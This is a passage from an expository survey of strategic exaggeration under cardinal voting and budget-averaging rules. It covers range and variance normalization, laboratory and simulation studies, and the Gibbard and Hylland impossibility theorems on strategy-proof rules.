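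A voter's best report can be moderate and still be dishonest. In another of Smith's examples, a voter faces one known ballot and one completely random one, and has utilities of 1, 0.832 and 0 for three candidates. Reporting about 0.83 for the middle candidate yields an expected utility of 0.844, which beats both extremes (0.835 for a report of 1 and 0.836 for a report of 0). But a report of about 0.58 yields 0.851. Few parties and poor information can therefore reduce exaggeration without eliminating it, although the differences in expected utility in this example are small.

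### Shares set by averaging

Groups can also divide a budget by averaging the splits that the parties propose. Since each proposal adds up to 100%, the rule works much like unit-sum normalization. Suppose one party wants a project to receive 60% of a fund and another wants it to receive 20%. Honest proposals would give the project 40%. But the first party can get the 60% it wants by proposing 100%. The second party then does best to propose 0%, which leaves the project with 50%, and neither party can gain by changing its proposal again.

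Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, analyse this rule for parties who like a result less the further it is from their ideal share. Each party proposes whatever brings the average to its ideal, or goes to the extreme if it can't pull the average that far. In equilibrium, everyone who wants more than the result proposes 100%, and everyone who wants less proposes 0%. The result is unique. For n parties with equal weight, it is the median of their n ideal shares and the n − 1 fractions 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. In the example, this is the median of 20%, 50% and 60%. (A rule that applied the same formula directly to the parties' reports would be strategy-proof.)

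With many parties of equal weight, the result is the share y at which a fraction y of them want more than y. Renault and Trannoy use this to bound the damage from exaggeration. If a is the average of the ideal shares, the result must lie between 1 − √(1 − a) and √a. For an average of 50%, this range is 29% to 71%, so strategy can move the result at most about 21 percentage points from the average. The result would reach the lower limit if 29% of the parties wanted the project to get everything and 71% wanted it to get 29%. The larger group would propose 0% and the smaller group 100%, and the project would get 29%, as the larger group wanted.

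A majority vote gives the project the median ideal share, which can be further from the average ideal. If 51% of parties want to give the project nothing and 49% want to give it everything, a majority vote gives it nothing, while averaging gives it 49%. Averaging loses this clear advantage when the average ideal is below a quarter or above three quarters. If most parties want a share close to 0, they can't exaggerate downwards much, but those who want a moderate share can exaggerate upwards a lot.

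Some taxes work like this rule, with each taxpayer's vote weighted by the amount of tax. In Spain, taxpayers can choose whether the Catholic Church or non-governmental organizations receive a small share of their income tax, at most 0.5%. French firms choose which schools and training programmes receive their training tax, and according to Renault and Trannoy, they typically fund a single institution, especially if they are small. The theory predicts such extreme choices, but firms may also choose a single institution because it takes the least work.

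Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, tested averaging in a laboratory. Their 120 participants, in groups of five, divided 100 units of money among three projects. Half the groups used the average of the proposals. The other half used the median proposal for each project, scaled so that the three amounts added to 100. Each participant had an ideal division and earned less the further the result was from it. Each group played with three different sets of ideals, for five rounds in which members didn't know each other's ideals and three in which they did.

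Under averaging, only 6.18% of proposals were honest, compared with 18.96% under the median rule. About 36% of proposals under averaging matched the predicted equilibrium exactly, and 49% came within 10% of it. Participants who didn't know one another's ideals learned quickly, with honest proposals falling from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. Only 11% of proposals matched the equilibrium when it required some participants to back a project other than the one closest to their own ideal. Renault and Trannoy mention an earlier experiment by Marchese and Montefiori that found weaker exaggeration, with results between the honest and the strategic ones.

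Most proposals under the median rule were also dishonest, but many of these lies didn't hurt the liar, because a participant who isn't at the median can often change a proposal without affecting the result. About 60% of proposals under this rule were best responses if everyone else was honest. In two of the four sets of ideals, the scaling step allowed one participant to gain by lying, but nobody in that position found the right lie.

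Participants also earned more under the median rule, with an average of 39.27 points per round compared with 33.33 under averaging. Puppe and Rollmann had chosen the ideals so that both rules had the same predicted equilibrium results, so those predictions can't explain the difference. The payment scheme may partly explain it. A result exactly at a participant's ideal earned 200 points, but one 10 units away earned about 64, which favours a rule whose result is often exactly somebody's ideal. When they measured total distance from the ideals instead, the median rule still did better, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

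### Whether exaggeration lowers total utility

Strategic voting can be good for the group. In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, Lehtinen (2008) simulated elections with 2,001 voters and three candidates, running 2,000 elections for each set of assumptions. Voters had random utilities and received noisy signals, like opinion polls, about each candidate's support. Lehtinen compared sincere voters with voters who maximized their expected utility given these signals, and counted how often the candidate with the highest total utility won. Under plurality voting, that candidate won significantly more often when voters were strategic. Under approval voting, that candidate usually won either way, often close to 100% of the time.

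Lehtinen's sincere approval voters approve every candidate above their own average, which is what the gain formula recommends under ignorance. Both kinds of voters therefore cast all-or-nothing ballots. The simulations don't compare approval voting with honest range voting, but they suggest that a large group can usually choose well even when its ballots lose all their nuance.

This works because voters are more likely to approve a second choice if they like it strongly. In one setting, 87% of voters whose second choice was a widely liked candidate approved that candidate too, compared with 12% of voters whose second choice was widely disliked. We can therefore infer a lot about intensity from the number of approvals, though little from any single ballot. The mechanism needs many voters with varied utilities and beliefs. With 21 voters, the best candidate won less often throughout. Among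 the 11 parties with P's utilities and the nine with Q's, it fails completely, because parties with the same utilities and knowledge all report the same thing.

The results also depend on what voters believe. When Lehtinen made voters unrealistically confident in their signals, many approved only their favourite, and the best candidate won less often. Plurality voting did very well only if the signals contained some information about preference intensities and voters would not abandon their favourite for a candidate they barely preferred to the worst one. Stretching some voters' utility scales and shrinking others' changed the figures, but strategic behaviour was still relatively beneficial.

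The effect of strategic voting on welfare also depends on whether everyone is equally strategic. In *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007), strategic voting raised total utility under a rule that awards points by rank, even when only some kinds of voters were strategic. The paper warns that under many other rules, strategic voting can help much less, or do harm, if only some kinds of voters do it. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) describes a model of two political parties in which total welfare is lowest when only one party's voters are strategic and highest when everyone is.

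The running example matches this model on one-sided strategy but not on honesty. If only P exaggerates, A wins and the normalized utilities total 1.7. If both exaggerate, the coin toss gives an expected total of 1.75. Honest reports give 1.8, and no exaggeration can raise the total further, because the summing rule already picks the highest normalized total when everyone is honest. Strategic voting can improve on sincere plurality voting because a sincere plurality ballot doesn't record intensity. If P reports 1, 0 and 0, Q gets 0.7 by staying honest and expects 0.85 by exaggerating too.

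## Variance normalization: when honesty pays and when it fails

Range normalization limits each reported value separately, so a party can push every value to 0 or 1 without giving anything up. Variance normalization limits the spread of the whole report, so exaggerating one difference shrinks the others. Under the right conditions, this makes the honest report the best one. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the main case for this scale, which is based on fairness rather than incentives, but much of the mathematics is the same.

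### Equal distance from indifference

The article is about what it would mean to give two moral theories, or two people, an equal say. A party that is indifferent among all the options has no effect on the choice, so we can measure a party's say by the distance between its report and indifference.

If we treat a report on three options as a point in space, P's report is the point (1, 0.8, 0). The indifferent reports form the line on which all three numbers are equal. The point on that line nearest to P's report is (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), where 0.6 is P's average utility, and the distance to it is

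√(0.4² + 0.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.75

For any report on k options, the distance from indifference is √k times the standard deviation, so putting every party at the same distance gives them all the same variance.

The answer depends on how one measures distance. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the same argument supports equalizing the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of a party's values from their median. If distance is the largest single difference, the argument supports range normalization. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord lean towards ordinary straight-line distance, which treats all directions in the space alike, but they concede that it isn't obviously the right measure.

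None of these distances supports unit-sum normalization. Suppose one party loves A and is indifferent between B and C, while another hates C and is indifferent between A and B. Their preferences are mirror images, so if they have an equal say, the gap between best and worst options should be the same for both. Unit-sum normalization gives A, B and C values of 1, 0 and 0 for the first party and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the second, so the first party's gap is twice as large.

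### All-or-nothing moralities

The article's main case against range normalization contrasts two kinds of moral theory. A Bipolar theory puts almost every option at one of two levels, such as permissible and forbidden. An Outlier theory rates most options about the same but a few as extremely good or bad.

In the article's example, Sophie has 1% confidence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalization makes a lie as bad under absolutism as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism. Saving a few people is a tiny fraction of the utilitarian range, so Sophie must tell the truth. She would have to even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

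Variance normalization reduces this advantage without removing it. Suppose there are 100 options. A Bipolar theory puts half of them at 0 and half at 1, while an Outlier theory puts one at 0, one at 1 and spreads the other 98 evenly between 0.49 and 0.51. Under range normalization, the Bipolar theory's gap between a permissible and a forbidden option is 50 times the largest gap between any two of the Outlier theory's 98 middle options. Under variance normalization, it is about seven times as large.

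Theories can't change what they imply, but a party can pretend to hold a Bipolar morality. Suppose a party's true utilities for 100 options are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but it claims that the top half are all perfectly acceptable and the bottom half all intolerable. Under range normalization, the average gap between the halves in its report roughly doubles, from 0.5 to 1. Under variance normalization, the gap grows only from 1.73 to 2, because the claim also increases the spread, which the rule scales back down. Under both rules the party gives up any influence over choices within each half, but it gains much more influence over choices between the halves under range normalization.

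### The value of a tiny vote

The article's second argument starts from voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election when nobody knows how the others will vote. If someone's confidence in a theory rises very slightly, the chance that this moves the decision from y to x is proportional to the gap between x and y on the theory's normalized scale, just as it is for a small party's report. Giving every theory the same chance of changing the decision therefore means equalizing the average absolute difference between pairs of options.

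But some changes matter more than others. The chance of a change and its value to the theory are each proportional to the gap between the two options, so their product is proportional to the squared gap. The average squared gap between pairs of options is proportional to the variance, so equalizing the expected value of a tiny extra vote requires equalizing the variance.

The proof assumes that the options are interchangeable beforehand, so all are equally likely to win. It also assumes that an option's chance of being on the menu doesn't depend on which others are there. Because the extra vote is tiny, we can ignore near-ties among three or more options.

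One weakness of the argument is that it measures the value of a vote in units set by the normalization itself. Only variance normalization passes this test consistently, but passing it doesn't show that the parties benefit equally in any deeper sense. The incentive result doesn't have this weakness, because a party choosing what to report compares only its own possible gains.

### The honest report as the best report

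For a party that thinks every pair of options equally likely to tie, the expected gain is again proportional to the sum of (u(x) − m) × v(x), its true utilities measured from their average and multiplied by its reported values. Variance normalization sets the average of v(x) to 0 and makes the squares of the reported values add up to k, the number of options. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

sum of (u(x) − m) × v(x) ≤ √(sum of (u(x) − m)²) × √(sum of v(x)²)

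The party's true preferences fix the first square root on the right, and the rule fixes the second. The left side reaches this upper bound only if v(x) is a positive multiple of u(x) − m, and the rule requires that multiple to be 1/s, where s is the standard deviation of the party's true utilities. The best report is therefore (u(x) − m)/s, which the rule computes from honest utilities.

For P, the multipliers are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6:

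| P declares for A, B, C | After variance normalization | Sum of multiplier × report |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0 (honest) | 0.93, 0.46, −1.39 | 1.30 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 | 1.27 |
| 1, 0.6, 0 | 1.14, 0.16, −1.30 | 1.27 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 | 0.85 |

P does best by honestly declaring 0.8 for B, but it loses only about 2% of its possible gain if it declares 1 or 0.6 instead. Even a modest reason to lie, such as a hint about which plans are ahead, could easily outweigh that loss.

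The result goes back to Cotton-Barratt's *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013), a preprint that treats variance normalization as a form of range voting with a fixed variance and shows that voters do best to submit their own utility functions. The same inequality makes honesty best in quadratic voting, where votes cost the square of their number. Braverman (2021), in *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money*, points out that the result doesn't carry over unchanged to the choice of a single option, because even if a lottery makes the choice, the options' probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1.

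Other measures of spread don't have this property. If the rule fixes the mean absolute deviation, a party does best to use all of its allowed deviation on the one option whose utility is furthest from its average. For P that option is C, so P reports that it hates C and is indifferent between A and B. This raises its expected gain by about 7% over honest reporting. With ten options, the same strategy would hide a party's preferences among the other nine. Fixing the average absolute difference between pairs of utilities also leads to all-or-nothing reports.

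With three options, one can picture the variance limit as a circle around the possible reports, and the range and mean absolute deviation limits as hexagons. The best report on a hexagon is usually at a corner, whatever the exact utilities. On the circle, the best report points in exactly the same direction as the utilities, so it moves smoothly as they change.

### When the parties know the contenders

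If some ties are more likely than others, the multipliers change in the same way as under range normalization. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument still applies, but the best report is proportional to the new multipliers instead of the true utilities.

Suppose P thinks a tie between A and B is four times as likely as either of the other ties. Its multipliers are then proportional to 1.8, 0 and −1.8, and its best report is 1.22, 0 and −1.22. This report claims that B is only halfway between P's worst and best plans, when B is really worth 0.8. If Q is honest, this makes A win.

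If P is sure that the contest is between A and B, only the gap between them matters, and its multipliers are 0.2, −0.2 and 0. The best report becomes 1.22, −1.22 and 0, which puts C, P's worst plan, above B. Q's mirror image of this tactic is to report −1.22, 1.22 and 0:

| Reports | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | P's true utility | Q's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1.24 | 1.50 | −2.74 | 0.8 | 1 |
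| P tactical, Q honest | 1.54 | −0.19 | −1.35 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Both tactical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

When both are tactical, all three plans tie, so a random draw has a one-in-three chance of picking C, which both consider the worst. Each party expects less than it would get if either A or B were chosen for certain. The result was much milder under range normalization, because only A and B tied and the coin toss between them was worth 0.9 to P and 0.85 to Q.

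The difference comes from what each party does with C. Under range normalization, P can score both B and C at 0 and still get the largest possible gap between A and B. Under variance normalization, a low score for C uses up some of the fixed variance, so P's gap is 2.45 with C in the middle but only 2.12 with C at the bottom next to B. If both parties played safe by leaving C at the bottom, A and B would tie and C would lose. But either party could then win outright by moving C to the middle.

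The three-way tie isn't stable either. If P expects Q to stick to its tactical report, P does better to report honestly and accept B, which is worth 0.8 to P. If Q expects P to stick to its tactical report, Q does better to report honestly and accept A, which is worth 0.7 to Q. So each party has a reason to commit publicly to a false report before the other does.

In a larger group, these tactics can elect C. Suppose ten parties have P's utilities, ten have Q's, and one wants C and is indifferent between A and B. If the first 20 treat the choice as a contest between A and B, their reports cancel. The last party's report then decides the outcome, and C wins by 1.41 to −0.71, even though 20 of the 21 parties consider C the worst plan. Under range normalization, A and B would have 10 points each and C would have 1.

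Braverman argues that no fixed scale can remove the incentive to lie in cases like this. Suppose one voter values A, B and C at 12, 11 and −23, and a second values them at 2, 1 and −3. (The second voter has the same preferences as P, in different units.) Both prefer A to B by one unit, but the first hates C far more. Variance normalization shrinks the gap between A and B to 0.06 for the first voter and 0.46 for the second. If everyone dislikes C and the real choice is between A and B, the first voter gains by reporting the second voter's values.

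To prevent this, the scale would have to give C almost no weight. But which options are in contention depends on how the rule scales the reports, so the definition would be circular. The 21 parties have the same problem, since they shift their influence away from C because they assume it can't win, and that shift allows it to win.

### One decision at a time or all at once

All these examples use a narrow scale, which covers only the three plans at hand. One reason why MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer a broad scale, based on expected variance over all the decisions that might arise, is that every narrow scale can lead to cycles. In their example, a person has different levels of confidence in three moral theories, which value options X, Y and Z as follows:

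| | First theory (40%) | Second theory (30%) | Third theory (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow scale reflects only which one each theory prefers. The person therefore chooses Y over X (70% to 30%), Z over Y (70% to 30%) and X over Z (60% to 40%). Whoever controls the order of the choices could move this person from X to Y to Z and back to X.

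A broad scale avoids the cycle. If all three pairs are equally likely to come up, the theories have the same expected variance, so the numbers in the table need no rescaling. The weighted totals are 0.9 for X, 1.0 for Y and 1.1 for Z, so in every menu Z beats Y and both beat X. Z beats X even though only the first theory, which has 40% of the person's confidence, favors it, because the choice between Z and X matters twice as much on that theory as on either of the others.

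The paper puts more weight on this sensitivity to stakes than on avoiding cycles, since a choice about whether to lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. It fixes the weights at the initial probabilities of the possible decisions. If the weights changed with experience, the scale would too, and someone might choose an option knowing they would later wish they had chosen another.

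For parties that report for themselves, a broad scale makes it harder to tailor a report to the decision at hand. If P must submit its utilities for every possible decision in advance, it has to report before it learns that A and B are the contenders. But the group then has to collect far more information that it can't check. With ten possible decisions of three options each, a broad report has 19 free numbers instead of one, most of them about decisions that may never come up.

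Even if P thinks that all ties within a decision are equally likely, honesty is best only if P agrees with the group about how likely each decision is. The same algebra shows that P should multiply its true utilities for each decision by the ratio of its own probability for that decision to the group's agreed probability. If P thinks a decision is twice as likely as the group does, it should double its stated stakes there. If P knows that a decision will never arise, it should report indifference about it and save its influence for the rest.

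A broad scale works better when someone can compute the preferences instead of asking for them. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained software agents by trial and error to act on several moral theories at once. In one version, each theory had a voting budget, and a learning algorithm used it to get as much as possible for that theory. The algorithm voted tactically. It might put a theory's whole budget on an action that the theory only slightly favored, so compromises lost, and it had no reason to use fewer votes when little was at stake.

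In the other version, the program calculated the expected value of each action under each theory, then scaled these values by their average variance across the situations the agent encountered. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that, under certain assumptions, a form of this method arises if the theories vote strategically but can choose only the scale and zero point of their votes. The program guarantees that the votes are otherwise honest. Real parties would need some other safeguard against misreporting the shape of their preferences.

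The agent's behaviour also affects which situations set the scale, so a change in its behaviour can change the theories' relative influence. Among people, a party with some control over which decisions arise could try to exploit this.

### Small groups and coalitions

The honesty result also assumes that each party is small compared with its uncertainty about the others' totals. It fails with two parties, even if P has no idea what Q will report. With three options, variance-normalized reports can be drawn as arrows of equal length that differ only in direction. The sum of two arrows points halfway between them, and an option wins if the sum points into its third of the circle. If Q's arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, the sum is equally likely to point anywhere within a quarter turn of P's arrow.

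P therefore wants this half circle to cover all of A's third, with the remainder in B's, and can achieve this by reporting 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Plan A then wins two times in three and B one time in three, which is worth 0.93 to P on average. If P is honest, A wins only 56% of the time and B 44%, which is worth 0.91. The gain is small, but every party that ranks A above B and B above C has the same best report, however strongly it feels about B, so the reports reveal only the parties' rankings. If P has many equally unpredictable partners instead of one, its best report is closer to the honest one.

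Coalitions cause trouble in groups of any size. Braverman gives the example of two voters whose utilities for plans A, B and C are 1, 1, −2 and 1, −2, 1. Both rank A joint first, but they disagree about B and C, so much of their influence cancels out. If both instead report 2, −1, −1, their combined effect on the totals doubles. In a large group where all ties are equally likely, neither could gain by lying alone, but lying together doubles the benefit each expects from the two reports combined. Braverman notes that in politics this kind of collusion amounts to forming a party.

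Under variance normalization, we can therefore safely expect honesty only from parties that are small, act alone and have no idea which options are in contention. A different rule can remove the need for parties to be small. In *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, Kim (2013) studies voters with independent private preferences who regard all the options as interchangeable beforehand. Kim designs a rule that uses the strength of preferences, makes honesty each voter's best strategy on average and produces more total utility than any rule based on rankings alone. But parties arguing over specific plans for a shared fund usually have some idea which plans are likely to win.

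## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Under the rules described so far, honesty is the best strategy only for parties with particular beliefs, if for anyone. Some rules make honesty the best strategy whatever the others report, but a series of theorems shows that these rules are few and can make little use of the intensity of preferences.

### Choosing from a menu

If the other parties' reports stay fixed, each report P could submit leads to some outcome, and these outcomes form a menu. P can't change the menu by changing its report, only pick a different item from it. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when reporting honestly gets every party the item it likes best from every menu it could face.

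The summing rule fails this test, because P's menu in the running example includes its favourite, A, but its honest report picks B.

If a rule never uses chance, every item on the menu is a single plan. P's best item is then the available plan it ranks highest, whether it values B at 0.8 or 0.1. So a strategy-proof rule without chance can't respond to how strongly agents prefer one plan to another, even if they report their preferences as numbers.

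Lotteries make intensity relevant, because a party's choice between lotteries depends on it. Suppose everyone knows that P ranks A first, B second and C third, but not how much it values B. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, construct a rule for this case. P reports a value t for B, between 0 and 1, and the rule sets these chances:

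- A: 1/2 − t²/4
- B: t/2
- C: 1/2 − t/2 + t²/4

Raising t increases B's share, but each added percentage point of B takes t points from A and 1 − t points from C. P values B at 0.8 and C at 0, so it gains by raising t until each added point of B takes 0.8 points from A. This happens at P's honest report, t = 0.8. The honest report is worth 0.66 to P, compared with 0.65 for a report of 0.6.

The rule achieves this honesty by wasting chances on C, which wins 26% of the time if P is honest and at least 25% of the time whatever P reports. P would get 1 if A always won.

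### Gibbard's and Hylland's theorems

Gibbard's 1973 theorem covers rules that don't use chance. As Gibbard restated it in 1977, any such rule that uses the parties' rankings to pick one option is manipulable, has at most two possible outcomes, or is dictatorial, meaning that one party always gets its favourite among the possible outcomes. Mark Satterthwaite proved the same result independently. The theorem assumes that a party may rank the options in any order. By the menu argument, it also covers rules that collect scores instead of rankings.

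The 1977 paper extended the theorem to rules that use rankings to set each option's probability of being chosen. If such a rule is strategy-proof, it must be a probability mixture of unilateral schemes, which use only one party's ranking, and duple schemes, which can only choose between two options fixed in advance. For example, drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them is a mixture of duple schemes. With three plans, a plan that everybody ranks first still loses a third of the time under this rule, because the draw leaves it out. If there are at least three options and a strategy-proof rule never picks one that everyone ranks below another, the rule must be a random dictatorship.

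In 1978 Gibbard extended the result from rankings to any kind of message, such as scores from 0 to 100, as long as each party has a finite number to choose from. If every party, whatever its utilities, has a message that is best no matter what the others send, the rule is again a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. The unilateral schemes can now respond to intensity, for example by letting P choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, point out that the proof needs the number of messages to be finite, so it doesn't cover rules that let parties report any utilities.

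*Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) states a theorem from an unpublished 1980 paper by Aanund Hylland. The theorem applies when there are at least three options and each party has a unique favourite and may report any range-normalized utilities consistent with that. It covers rules that turn the reports into a lottery and respect unanimity, meaning that an option wins for certain if it is every party's favourite. Such a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is a random dictatorship, in which each party's chance of being the dictator doesn't depend on the reports.

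If unanimity is not required, a strategy-proof rule can use everyone's intensities. Suppose each of three plans gets a chance of 1/3 plus 0.236 times the parties' average variance-normalized value for it. A larger multiplier could make some chances negative. P's report then adds to its expected utility in proportion to the sum of (u(x) − m) × v(x). This sum is highest when P is honest, by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument for variance normalization. Here P needs no particular beliefs about the others, because its report has the same effect on the chances whatever they do. But a plan that everyone ranks first has at most a two-thirds chance of being chosen, and with ten plans the same construction gives it at most a 20% chance.

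### The proof and its gap

Dutta and colleagues' proof relies on parties that are almost indifferent between two options. Suppose there are two parties, P and Q. P's favourite is A and Q's is B, but Q values A at 0.999. If Q falsely named A as its favourite, unanimity would make A certain, which is worth 0.999 to Q. Q's honest report must be worth at least as much, so the rule must give almost all the probability to A and B.

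P then wants A to have as large a chance as possible. If some reports with A on top gave A a larger chance than others, P would always submit one of those. The split between A and B therefore can't depend on the rest of P's report. The next steps show that the split is the same for every pair of options, and also when P is the one who is almost indifferent. P thus controls a fixed chance, and Q controls the rest.

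The proof must also rule out compromises. Suppose a third option that is nobody's favourite had some chance of winning. Under a strategy-proof rule, raising a party's reported utility for an option can't lower that option's chance, so the compromise would keep its chance if both parties valued it almost as much as their favourites. To stop both parties from lying then, the rule would have to count the compromise's chance as part of both P's fixed chance and Q's. Those two fixed chances would add up to more than 1 unless the compromise had no chance. The proof extends to larger groups by treating two parties as one.

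The step that exchanges the roles of P and Q is faulty because it swaps the order of two limits without justification. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) credit John Hegeman with noticing this in their erratum to *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*. They could repair only half of the step without a further assumption. Assuming that an option everyone ranks last never wins would be enough. Few groups would object to that condition, so the gap matters more to the mathematics than to the design of rules. Hylland's own proof was different.

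### What continuity excludes

Ehlers and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming unanimity or normalized reports. They show that a strategy-proof rule can respond to the scale of a report only in exceptional cases, such as when a party is exactly indifferent between two lotteries. These exceptions disappear if the rule is also continuous, meaning that small enough changes in a report change the chances only slightly. Normalization therefore removes almost no information that a strategy-proof rule could have used.

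Their stronger theorem is that a strategy-proof, uniformly continuous rule can use only rankings. Ordinary continuity means that a small enough change in a report changes the outcome only slightly, but how small is enough can depend on the report. Uniform continuity requires one threshold for all reports with the same ranking. If the reports 1, 0.8, 0 and 1, 0.2, 0 are both divided by a million, they differ by less than a millionth, so the rule must treat them almost alike. Since the rule ignores scale, it must treat the original reports almost alike too. Dividing by larger numbers brings the reports as close together as we like, so the rule must treat the originals exactly alike.

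Uniform continuity excludes every rule that normalizes reports and then responds to their shape, because normalization magnifies tiny differences between tiny reports. The rule that sold P chances of B is continuous, but not uniformly. Heo and Manjunath (2025), in *Ordinality in Random Allocation*, also regard the condition as strong, and use a milder one that applies only to normalized utilities. They show that, under this milder condition, some truthful and efficient rules for assigning three objects to three people must use rankings alone. Their problem is different, however, because each person cares only about their own object. For a group that has already chosen to normalize, Hylland's theorem is the more serious obstacle, since unanimity is much harder to give up than uniform continuity.

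### Fixed shares

If P and Q have equal chances under a random dictatorship, A and B each win half the time. P expects 0.9 and Q expects 0.85, compared with 0.8 and 1 from the honest compromise, so the total falls from 1.8 to 1.75. These are the same payoffs P and Q expected when both exaggerated under range normalization, but now neither has to guess what the other will do.

When the resource is divisible, the chances can become shares of it. If P and Q value money spent on each plan in proportion to the amount, each can control half the fund and spend it on its favourite plan. No truthful rule that respects unanimity can then move money towards the party with more at stake. Chances and shares are equivalent only if values are proportional in this way. If the first part of the money spent on A did more good than the rest, P's best use of its half would depend on whether Q was also funding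 A.

Random dictatorship does well in the running example because each party likes the other's favourite. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 people who each have a different favourite but all rank the same other option second. Random dictatorship never picks this shared second choice. If everyone valued it at 0.99 and other people's favourites at 0, it would produce a total value of 990, compared with 1 for a random favourite.

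Everyone in that example would rather have the compromise for certain than the lottery. Gibbard proved that outright dictatorship is the only truthful rule based on rankings that never produces a lottery everyone would exchange for another one. Random dictatorship is fairer, but it can adopt an option that all but one of the parties consider the worst.

### How much total utility honesty costs

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen measure this cost by comparing a rule's expected total of range-normalized utilities with the highest possible total. They judge each rule by its worst case. For three options and many parties, they find:

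| Truthful rule | Guaranteed fraction of the best total |
|---|---|
| Random option | 0.33 |
| Random party's favourite | About 0.5 |
| Best rule using one random party's ranking | 0.610 to 0.611 |
| Best rule using everyone's rankings | 0.616 to 0.641 |
| Best rule using one random party's utilities | More than 0.660 |

Random dictatorship does badly when half the parties rank the options A, B, C, the other half rank them C, B, A, and everyone values B at almost 1. The final row shows that a truthful rule can do somewhat better by using intensity, but by Hylland's theorem it must give up unanimity to do so. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove that no truthful rule can guarantee 94% of the best total when there are more than two options.

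With many options, the guarantees become very weak. For m options, choosing a random party's favourite guarantees only about 1/m of the best total. Lee (2019), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, does better by using that rule half the time and otherwise drawing at random from a random party's top m<sup>1/3</sup> options. This guarantees a fraction of the order of m<sup>−2/3</sup>, which for 1,000 options is around 1/100 instead of 1/1,000, ignoring constant factors. Lee calls this the best possible order, but the matching limit from Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen covers only rules that use rankings or consult a single random party. A truthful rule that combined everyone's utilities might still do better.

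Similar limits hold under unit-sum normalization. *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Bhaskar and Ghosh, 2018) shows that with m options, the best possible total can exceed a truthful rule's total by a factor of at least the order of √m, or of m if the rule respects unanimity. With 100 options, these factors are around 10 and 100.

These figures are worst cases, and an actual group may lose far less. In the running example, random dictatorship keeps 97% of the best total. A rule can also do much better if it only has to be approximately truthful, meaning that people can gain at most a little by lying. Bhaskar and Ghosh construct such a rule, and its total is always close to the best.

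### Ruling out near-ties

Hylland's theorem assumes that parties may have any utilities, and its proof depends on parties that are almost indifferent between their top two options. Dutta and colleagues show that other truthful rules become possible if a party's utilities for any two options must be equal or differ by at least some minimum amount. As that minimum shrinks, the rules approach random dictatorships.

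In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) studies a rule that picks an option for certain if all but k parties rank it first, and otherwise draws a random party's favourite. Suppose k is 1 and there are ten parties, of which eight want B, one wants C and one, P, wants A. P values A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0. If P is honest, it gets a lottery worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.74. If it claims to want B, B wins for certain, which is worth 0.8. With C still at 0, P gains by lying whenever it values B above 0.5.

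In general, the rule is truthful for parties whose utility gap between their first and second choices is at least k times the gap between their second choice and their worst. Lederer proves that if parties may be nearly indifferent between their top two options, no truthful rule can be much more decisive than random dictatorship without sometimes picking an option that everyone ranks below another. Restricting utilities this way therefore helps least when parties like their top two options almost equally, which is when a compromise would be most valuable.

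### Honesty on average

A group can also require less than strategy-proofness. Bayesian incentive compatibility requires only that honesty be best on average, and it allows Kim's rule, which beats every rule based on rankings.

Kim illustrates the idea with two parties and three options. All rankings are equally likely, and the value of a party's middle option is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each party reports its ranking and whether its middle value is above or below about 0.71. The rule gives 1 point to each party's favourite and 0 to its worst option. The middle option gets 0.85 points if the party reports a value above the threshold and 0.35 if it reports one below, which are the average values in those two ranges. The option with the most points wins.

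A party that claims a high middle value makes its middle option more likely and both its favourite and its worst option less likely. Kim sets the threshold at the value where a party is indifferent between the two claims, so everyone above it prefers to claim a high value and everyone below it a low one. The first and last figures in this table follow from Kim's assumptions, and Kim gives the other two:

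| Rule | Expected total for the two parties |
|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 1.500 |
| Best rule using rankings | 1.583 |
| Kim's rule | 1.625 |
| Summing rule, if everyone were honest | 1.639 |

Kim's rule achieves three quarters of the improvement over the best ranking rule that knowing the intensity of preferences could bring, although each party reports only one extra bit.

The general theorem needs at least five parties, whose utilities are independent and follow the same distribution, and options that look interchangeable in advance. The last condition is easily violated. In the example, the best ranking rule gives 1, 0.5 and 0 points to a party's first, second and third choices, and parties have no reason to misreport their rankings. But Kim shows that if parties expect A to be unpopular, someone who slightly prefers A to B and likes C least gains by ranking B first, because this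 makes C less likely to win. P and Q are in a similar position, since both know that nobody wants C.

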